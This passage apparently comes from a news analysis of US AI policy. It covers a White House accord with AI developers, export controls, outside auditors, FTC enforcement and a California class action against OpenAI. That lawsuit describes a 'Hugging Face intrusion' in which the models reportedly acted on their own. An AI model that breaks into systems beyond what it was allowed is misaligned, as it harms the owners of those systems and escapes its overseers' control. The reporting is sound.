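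His success was also less complete than it looks. He had warned that companies might end up needing the government's permission to release a model. Neither the accord nor the task force's charter reportedly restricts the powers that Lutnick used against Anthropic in June. If an auditor finds a serious problem and the company releases the model anyway, officials could still use export controls. The companies know this, which may be partly why they keep agreeing to voluntary requests.

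Bessent's side did not get the form of oversight it wanted, but the subject of oversight moved in its favour. In May the White House was debating a test for hacking skills. By December the largest developers had promised to monitor their models' behaviour, hire outside auditors and involve their boards. They might have done some of this without the White House, since several already had safety teams and some had asked for rules.

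Older laws may bind AI developers more than anything the White House agreed in the autumn. Plaintiffs in a California class action accuse OpenAI of breaking a state computer crime law in the Hugging Face intrusion, and argue that it is no defence that the models acted on their own. If that argument succeeds, developers would have a strong financial reason to control their models, regardless of what they promised Trump.

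The FTC could also make parts of the accord enforceable, although Trump left it off his list of agencies in September. It can act against companies that deceive consumers, including by breaking public promises. A company that told customers an outside auditor had approved its model, when none had, would be taking a legal risk. The commission would have a much weaker case against one that merely missed the 31 December deadline. Ferguson, its chairman, helped the task force set that deadline, and he would have to decide whether to investigate companies whose cooperation the task force still needs.
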